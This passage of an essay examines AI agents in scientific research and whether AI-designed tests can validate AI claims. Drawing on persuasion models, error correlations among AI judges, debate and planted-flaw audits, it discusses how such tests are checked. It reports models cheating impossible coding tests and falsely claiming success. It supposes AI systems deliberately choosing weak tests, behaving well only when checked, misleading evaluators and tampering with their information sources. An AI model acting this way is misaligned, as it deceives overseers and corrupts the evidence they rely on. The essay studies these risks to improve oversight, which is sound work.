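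The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria the agent had set in advance. The agent still ruled the run inconclusive because two control measurements had failed. Shifting every pulse by the same amount had changed the signal when it should not have. A second agent found that the signal had drifted upwards by 7.6 percent during the morning and had jumped by another 2.9 percent at 11:48, when somebody switched on the lights. The agents changed the order of the measurements, kept the criteria and ran the experiment again. In thousandths of a count per shot, the law predicted a contrast of 39.7 ± 1.3, interpolation predicted zero, and the measured value was 40.0 ± 0.4.

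People had built and described the apparatus, set its safety limits, and written each agent's instructions, including the criteria for judging proposals. The workflow required the principal investigator agent to ask whether a test would distinguish the prediction from its rivals, but the agent had to work out from the mathematics that this particular test would not. Refusing a result that met every accuracy target is also the opposite of what Kirgis and colleagues saw.

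This is one investigation, described by the people who built the system, so it shows that such judgment is possible but not how often it occurs. The test was also less demanding than it appears from the numbers. The interpolation methods used only five of the ten calibration measurements, so the experiment mainly showed that the shorter sequences supply the missing information, as the law predicts. It didn't test the law against every plausible alternative.

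*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which a scientist worked alongside AI agents. The agents, built on Claude Code, controlled an X-ray beam, analysed the scattering from films of tiny crystals and chose where to measure next. The scientist set the objectives and changed them along the way. People had also written the agents' guidelines, with some help from AI, and supplied established software for the physics.

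The scientist wrote less than 1 percent of the text in the team's conversations but proposed about a fifth of the ideas. In each session, between 8 and 18 percent of all corrections were cases where the scientist caught someone else's error. Several of these errors were visible only to someone looking at the output with the sample in mind. In one case, an agent had confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres. The setting had no effect, and the scientist saw on the map that the points were still 0.05 millimetres apart. In another, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure.

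The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and most of each other's. Most corrections involved more than one participant. An AI system did the counting, with checks by other models and by people, and the figures cover only one scientist at one instrument. They suggest that human and AI judgment can overlap a good deal without being interchangeable, but they can't show what would have happened without the scientist.

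The remaining successes fit Bisht and colleagues' description more closely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. They worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. Their methods significantly reduced the targeted behaviour, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, longer simulated conversations and models up to 4.7 times larger.

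Those extra checks make it less likely that the agents had merely learned to raise one score. But people had named each failure in advance and chosen benchmarks to measure it. The researchers picked these problems partly because success was measurable, and contrast them with harder ones, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. The agents had to judge which training method to try next, but not what would count as evidence that a model is honest.

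In the vorinostat study, both successful targets came from Co-Scientist and none came from Gary Peltz. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the five targets, both would have been Co-Scientist's 30 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that its judgment was better. The comparison also covers only the choice of what to test, because people decided the rest of the design and picked which of Co-Scientist's hypotheses to pursue.

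Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg are developing a successor to the yeast robot Adam that is meant to improve models of biological systems with thousands of interacting parts. According to *Genesis* (2024), the finished system will run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day in a thousand computer-controlled miniature reactors. People have fixed the kinds of model and experiment in advance. The 2024 report mainly covers hardware and data systems, so it is better evidence about throughput than about judgment. King writes that no existing system has the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

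### How long "still" lasts

Many of these findings describe models that their developers have already replaced. GPT-4o, one of the three models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested, dates from 2024. The newest models that Ho and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with later models. If cited in late 2026 to show that science still needs expert judgment, such results partly reflect the abilities of earlier models.

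The gap between models and researchers can close quickly. On the decisions collected by Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026, scored 35.1 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, published eight weeks later in September, scored 59.5 percent. Another gain of that size, 24 points, would take a model past the researchers' 73.4 percent. On SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 approved 35.4 percent of the weak proposals, down from 94.5 percent for GPT-4o. Rowstron and Chadha report a significant rise in Albert's scores over six months. Forecasts can also lag behind what models can do. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents got past nearly all the errors they encountered.

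Progress hasn't been uniform. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 came out after Sol but scored close to it on the same decisions. Among the models that Ho and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each approved more than 70 percent of weak proposals, about twice GPT-5.4's rate. Two OpenAI models are too few to establish a trend. Astra's lead over Sol was 17 points without the files instead of 24, so part of it may come from giving less weight to a project's existing direction.

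Anyone who claims that experts are still needed should therefore specify the judgment, the model and the date. For example, there is good evidence that in October 2026 the best model tested was worse than newcomers at recognising when a computational project should change course. The diamond experiment is a counterexample to the broader claim that AI systems can't judge experiments.

Sun and colleagues use the senior researcher's correction as the answer key, so a model that judged better than the researcher would lose marks wherever the two disagreed. Even a perfect score couldn't show that a model judges better than the researcher, though matching the researcher may be enough to save the researcher's time.

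Bisht and colleagues give a reason to expect slower progress in laboratory science. Models learn largely from published papers, which rarely mention failed attempts, unreliable reagents or the measurements that experienced researchers distrust. Much of the judgment in the arsenic and OPERA cases was knowledge of this kind. A model can't recover an unrecorded fact by reasoning more, but an agent with an instrument can sometimes discover it by taking measurements. The agents in the diamond laboratory had included control measurements that exposed the disturbance from the room lights, so they didn't need to have read about it.

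## Whether AI-proposed experiments make validation circular

In the diamond laboratory, one team of AI agents derived the law, designed its test and judged the result. A physicist can still check their work, because the law is a one-line formula and the argument about interpolation takes a few minutes to follow. If the law had run to 200 pages and no physicist could work out what else might have produced the predicted signal, people would have only the agents' word that the test was demanding.

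The argument that validation then becomes circular goes like this:

1. An AI system makes a claim that no human can judge directly.
2. The same system designs the test of the claim.
3. A pass supports the claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false, which is Mayo's severity requirement.
4. No human can tell whether it would have failed.
5. So a pass gives people little reason to believe the claim that they didn't already have.

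Having one system produce both the claim and the test matters less than it may seem. Scientists usually test their own hypotheses, and their colleagues can object to the design. Co-Scientist proposed the DNA-mapping experiment for its own hypothesis about liver scarring, and people could still see that the experiment was a weak test of the mechanism.

The argument therefore depends on nobody understanding the test well enough to know what a pass means. This differs from the experimenter's regress, in which physicists understood their detectors but had no known answer to check them against. Specialists can probably still follow nearly all the experiments AI systems design in 2026, but a company or government office with no specialist to ask is already largely unable to vet them.

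### Where a weak test comes from

An AI system might propose a test that a false claim would pass because the claim and the test share a mistake, because its training rewarded passing results, or because it deliberately chose a weak test. The result looks the same to an outsider in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, give an example of a shared mistake. They replayed 31 archived runs in which AI agents tried to discover the laws of simulated physics worlds. Each agent chose experiments, watched how particles moved and submitted a law, which the benchmark compared with trajectories the agent hadn't seen. One agent experimented only under mild conditions, where a wrong force law and the right one predict almost the same motion. It submitted a wrong law that still matched every unseen trajectory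 to within the noise.

The agent had overlooked the conditions under which its law would fail, so it neither corrected the law nor ran the experiment that would have exposed the error. The benchmark also grades each agent's explanation, which is possible because its makers wrote the laws, whereas in real research nobody has the correct law to compare with.

Training can also produce weak tests. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI agents that do safety research on other AI systems, but the same thing could happen when AI systems design tests.

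Suppose an AI system proposes 100 weak tests. Eighty have obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time, and twenty have subtle flaws, which reviewers catch 10 percent of the time. The reviewers will approve about 8 tests with obvious flaws and 18 with subtle ones, so tests with subtle flaws go from 20 percent of the proposals to 69 percent of the approvals. If developers then train the system to produce more of what reviewers approved, most of the weak tests it proposes will come to have subtle flaws, even though nobody intended this.

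There is some evidence that current systems try to pass tests they can't pass honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people can still spot many such errors fairly easily.

A system whose goal was to get its claims accepted could also deliberately choose a weak test, without falsifying anything or hiding the design.

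### An honest test that misleads

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons perfectly about the results. The prosecutor can still gain a lot by choosing the investigation carefully.

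Their numbers also work for an experiment. Suppose an AI system wants a company to adopt its claims, each of which has a 0.3 chance of being true. The company adopts any claim that it thinks is at least 50 percent likely. The system designs a test that every true claim passes, and $q$ is the share of false claims that pass too. After a pass, the probability that the claim is true is

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7q}$$

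This equals 0.5 when $q$ is 3/7. Out of 100 claims, all 30 true ones then pass, along with 30 of the 70 false ones. The company adopts 60 claims, half of them false. Without a test it would have adopted none, and with a perfect test it would have adopted only the 30 true ones.

The company gains nothing from this test. It makes the right decision about 70 of the 100 claims, by adopting the 30 true ones and rejecting 40 false ones. It would also have been right 70 times if it had ignored the test and rejected every claim.

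A company that knows the design can protect itself by demanding stronger evidence. If it adopts a claim only when the probability that it is true reaches 90 percent, the system has to propose a test that no more than one in 21 false claims can pass. Then only a tenth of the claims the company adopts are false.

But this protection disappears if the company misjudges the design. Suppose it believes that only 10 percent of false claims pass, when the real share is 3/7. It would then think a claim that passes has an 81 percent chance of being true, when the real chance is 50 percent. It would adopt the claim even if it required an 80 percent chance.

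The system doesn't need to know more than the company about which claims are true, since in this model both start with the same prior of 0.3. A test that let through 3/7 of false claims by accident would do as much damage. But accidental flaws should vary from test to test, and many would be harmless, while a system that chooses tests to win approval will tend to choose ones that only just satisfy the company.

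### Honest results and badly chosen questions

One reply to the circularity argument is that an AI system may choose the experiment but not the result. King writes that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world isn't trying to deceive the scientist.

An AI-proposed experiment is still valuable if people run it and record the data themselves, because the system can't then invent a result. Physical experiments also produce effects that no designer planned, such as the jump in the diamond signal when somebody switched on the lights. A mistake shared by the claim and the test is therefore more likely to be noticed in a laboratory than in a purely written argument.

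But every result in the persuasion model is reported honestly too, and half the adoptions are still wrong. The heart drugs in CAST did suppress extra heartbeats, so a system that proposed measuring only that would have received a true but misleading answer. King himself says one danger of AI scientists is that they will "automate error."

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is fairly optimistic about evaluating AI research that experiments can check. He compares it with biology and physics, where people have a good record of recognising sound work. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting, where people who have to judge an answer can only think and argue about it.

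A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that ordinary experiments also depend on conceptual work. A measurement can rest on a wrong assumption that the people measuring don't notice, and noticing it takes thought rather than more data. This seems right, and it means an experiment nobody can vet shares some of the problems of conceptual research. Carlsmith answers that rival interpretations of an experiment often imply further predictions that people can test. This answer is only partial, because someone still has to think of the rival interpretation.

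### A system that looks for informative tests

If the problem is that AI systems aim to pass their tests, developers could try to build one without that aim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. It would assign probabilities to many competing theories and suggest experiments based on how much they should reveal about which theory is right. People would then run or simulate the experiments.

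A system that maximises expected information gain would choose the perfect test, or the closest thing to it that the laboratory could run, over the persuasive one. If the claim has a 0.3 chance of being true, the uncertainty before testing is 0.88 bits. A perfect test removes all of it, while the persuasive test, which passes 3/7 of false claims, removes only 0.28 bits on average.

The proposal does much less about shared mistakes, because the system would calculate information gain from its own theories. To learn which experiments are informative, it would sample one of its theories, sample a result that theory predicts, and train a second network on many such examples. If its theories don't include the true explanation, the system can overrate an experiment, like the expert who overlooked the third explanation of vorinostat.

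Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system designing real experiments might tamper with the sources of its information. They suggest having it plan as if the experiment could not affect its own computations. They present all this as a research plan, so it is still unclear whether developers can build such a system and keep it free of goals.

### Asking another AI system

A company could ask a different AI system to design a second test of the same claim. Suppose each test misses 20 percent of false claims. If the misses are independent, a false claim passes both tests only 4 percent of the time. If both tests miss the same claims, the second test catches nothing new and the rate stays at 20 percent.

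Most real cases probably fall in between. If each test has miss rate $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

The table applies this to a claim with a 0.3 chance of being true, on the assumption that true claims always pass. The three middle correlations come from research on AI judges, described below.

| Correlation between misses | False claims that pass both tests | Chance the claim is true after two passes |
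|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 91% |
| 0.07 | 5.1% | 89% |
| 0.21 | 7.4% | 85% |
| 0.56 | 13.0% | 77% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 68% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations by asking AI models which of two responses to a prompt was better. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two kinds of prompt, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Those three were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

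They also calculated how many independent judges a group of $n$ correlated ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

By this measure, the ten open judges count as about 3.5 judges and the three leading models as about 1.4. These figures describe how much the average vote would vary by chance, so they don't mean a company could get the same verdicts from three or four judges.

Using models from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. The average correlation between leading models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. A weak model could therefore provide a useful second opinion, but it also makes more mistakes. A mixed group of eleven models had less correlated errors than the three leading models, but its majority vote was right slightly less often,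 91.5 percent of the time compared with 93.3 percent.

Older research supports this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

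If that trend continues, agreement between AI systems will be less informative just when people depend on it most. The trend also makes an AI vetter likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error.

None of these studies measured test design, and some of the shared errors may come from wrong reference answers. If a few percent of the reference answers are wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong on those questions. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of the reference answers made little difference to the ten open judges, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time. Wrong reference answers could matter much more for models that are wrong on only 8 percent of the questions.

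*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the human version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which is about how novices can choose between experts whose arguments they can't judge. He pointed out that followers who would agree with a guru whether the guru was right or wrong add no evidence, however many of them there are. The novice needs supporters who would have disagreed if the guru had been wrong. By that standard, a second AI system is useful only if it can independently detect the first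 system's mistakes.

### Planting flaws

People who can't vet a test may still be able to measure how good a vetter is. They could take test designs they understand, alter some so that a false claim would pass, and see whether the vetter notices. LIGO used the same idea in its blind injections, which secretly added fake signals to see whether analysts would detect them.

Suppose the vetter catches all 59 of 59 planted flaws. If it really missed 5 percent of such flaws, its chance of catching all 59 would be

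$$0.95^{59}\approx0.049$$

If a vetter catches all 59 flaws in a trial, its miss rate is below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it had missed one of the 59, the limit would rise to about 8 percent. To lower the limit to 1 percent, it would have to catch 299 flaws in a row. The trial also needs plenty of sound designs, because a vetter that rejects everything catches every flaw, as GPT-5.4 would have done under the strict instructions in SoundnessBench.

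The limit applies only to flaws like those planted, and people can plant only flaws they have thought of. Before chemists learned that drug molecules can clump together and trap an enzyme, nobody would have planted that flaw in a screening design. Suppose the vetter misses 5 percent of the real flaws that resemble the planted ones and 60 percent of the rest. If each group makes up half of all real flaws, the vetter misses about 33 percent overall, even though it caught every planted flaw in the trial.

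Training can make this worse if developers use the planted flaws to train the system that designs the tests, because it may stop making those mistakes and keep making the others. They would then need flaws the system had never encountered to find out whether it had really improved.

He and colleagues propose a general rule that research agents should use one signal to guide their search and separate, protected evidence, which the search can't use, to decide what counts as a discovery. They compare AI research with fuzz testing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to a piece of software to find bugs. The program chooses its next input partly by how much of the code earlier inputs reached, but a separate check determines whether it has found a bug.

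The solution that scores best on an AI agent's own validation data may not score best on a hidden test. In an analysis of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, agents submitted the solution with the best validation score. They would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the one with the best hidden-test score.

Protected evidence is a good safeguard when training rewards passing tests, but a protected test can still be weak. The agent with the wrong force law never saw the trajectories used to grade it, yet its law matched them. He et al. leave it to people to judge the test, choose the problem and "ground the verdict". If no human can vet the protected test, their proposal doesn't remove the circularity.

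They did find a simple way to expose some shared mistakes. They gave an agent running measurements of how badly its law fitted its own data and what range of conditions it had tried. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, an agent without these measurements scored 0.4 for its explanation, below the pass mark of 0.75. An agent with them scored 1.0, and its errors in predicting motion were ninety times smaller. This result comes from only one pair of runs. A person who knows little physics could still read the same two measurements and ask why the agent had never tried high speeds.

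### Letting two systems argue about the test

In a debate over a test design, one AI system could defend the test while another tried to describe how the claim could pass even if it were false. A human judge would decide which system was right. Debate suits this problem because a flaw can be much easier to check than to find. In the diamond laboratory, someone who would never have thought of interpolation could still confirm that it predicted the same four results as the law.

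The defender has a harder job than the critic, since no single example can prove that a test has no flaws. When the critic finds nothing, that is strong evidence for the test only if the critic would probably have caught a flaw. A critic that tends to miss the same flaws as the defender won't report them. If developers reward the critic for finding real flaws, debate should therefore work better against a weak test that a system chose on purpose than against a mistake that both systems share.

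The judge also has to understand the objection. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems debated the relevant points and broke the work into small tasks. He adds that string theorists might be in a similar position if AI systems produced work beyond human ability. To test debate, he proposes having one AI system argue for a true answer and another for a false one, then seeing which versions of debate lead an initially ignorant judge to the truth. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in research and measuring whether AI help lets people find them. He reports no results from either experiment.

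Bowkis and colleagues also point out the difficulty of combining the answers. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that an AI system is safe, but all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, debaters could defend each paper successfully and the overall conclusion would still be far too confident. Debate usually breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, and has no good method yet for combining uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

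### Working up from tests people understand

People could start with simple tests that they can vet, use those to check a slightly harder kind of test, and continue from there. Astronomers measure distances this way. They find the distances of nearby stars by geometry, use those distances to work out the true brightness of certain pulsating stars, and then use pulsating stars of the same kind in other galaxies to find out how far away those galaxies are.

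The method works, but an error at one step affects every later one. In 1952 Walter Baade announced that astronomers had confused two types of pulsating star that differ in brightness. Correcting the mistake roughly doubled the estimated distances to other galaxies. Baade had noticed the problem because he had a check on the later step that didn't depend on the earlier ones. At the accepted distance to the Andromeda galaxy, a new telescope should have shown another kind of star there, but it didn't.

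A chain of AI-designed tests may not have such a check. If each step is 95 percent reliable when the earlier ones are sound, a chain of ten is about 60 percent reliable. Bowkis and colleagues consider a chain in which each generation of AI agents provides the evidence that the next is safe to use. The agents may share training data and methods, so an early mistake could pass through every generation.

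Carlsmith suggests studying how a system's performance carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2. Success would be some evidence that it will do well on level 3. Someone could do the same with experimental designs, by training a system on designs that a student can vet and checking it on designs that only a specialist can vet.

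This evidence is weakest at the step people care about most. A system might learn to avoid every flaw that specialists recognise without learning what makes a test severe, and its performance on levels 1 and 2 would look the same either way. Carlsmith also notes that the method fails if the system deliberately misleads the people studying it, since it could behave well on everything they can check.

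### Success in use

Using a claim in practice can also provide evidence for it. If an AI system proposes a theory of batteries, and factories use it to make batteries that last twice as long, the theory has passed many tests that the system didn't design. Users will run the batteries in heat and cold, with cheap chargers, and in conditions that nobody thought to list.

Goldman thought novices could judge experts partly by their record of predictions that novices can check. Most people can't follow the calculations behind a prediction of a solar eclipse, but anyone can see whether the sky goes dark at the stated time. An astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly has shown real knowledge to people who don't share it. An AI system could earn trust in the same way by correctly predicting results before anyone has obtained them, provided people can read those results for themselves.

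But a good record supports new claims only if they resemble the old ones. A system may be excellent at predicting how long batteries last and still be wrong about why, just as the agent in the simulated world predicted every motion with the wrong force law. Practical use, like any other test, also has limits, and it reveals quick, obvious failures much better than it reveals a small rise in the death rate.

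Bowkis and colleagues note that science has often recovered from poor judgment because later experiments exposed the mistakes, as happened with the ether that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. They argue that safety research on very powerful AI systems can't rely on this, because deploying a dangerous system by mistake could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected the error.

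### When the circle is vicious

Passing a test can be evidence for a claim even when the person judging the result can't vet the test. For example, a claim might have a 0.3 chance of being true and face a test that every true claim passes. Someone who has no idea what share of false claims would also pass might treat every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. A pass then raises the probability of the claim to 0.46. If the person suspects that the AI system prefers easy tests and puts the average at 0.9, a pass raises the probability only to 0.32.

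Repeating the test helps less than it would with a vetted design. If people knew that a false claim had an independent 50 percent chance of passing each time, ten passes would raise the probability that the claim is true from 30 to 99.8 percent. If they start with no idea what that chance is, ten passes raise the probability to only about 82 percent, because each pass also suggests that the test is easy. If the test has a fixed flaw that always produces the same result, the probability stays at the 46 percent reached after the first pass, however often they repeat it.

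The circularity is a problem when people's only reason to think the claim could have failed the test comes from the system itself, or from other systems likely to share its errors. The system's assurance would then be the same whether the test was good or bad. Any independent information about the test reduces the problem, even if it falls well short of a full vetting. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes evaluating work from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider who wrote it and how others reviewed it. In the same way, people who can't judge a test may be able to find out whether training rewarded the system for informative tests or for passing results.

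How much independent information people need depends on why the test might be weak. A shared mistake isn't designed to escape detection, so varied experiments and unfamiliar conditions have a fair chance of exposing it, and the circularity usually only weakens the evidence. Training that rewards passing is more serious because it selects for flaws that reviewers miss, so people need checks that the training never used. The worst case is a system that deliberately chooses weak tests. It can behave well whenever it expects people to be able to check, so a good record on the tests they understand may reveal almost nothing about the others.

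The consequences of a mistake also matter. A 46 percent chance that a claim is true may justify another month of experiments, but it wouldn't justify giving a drug to thousands of patients.
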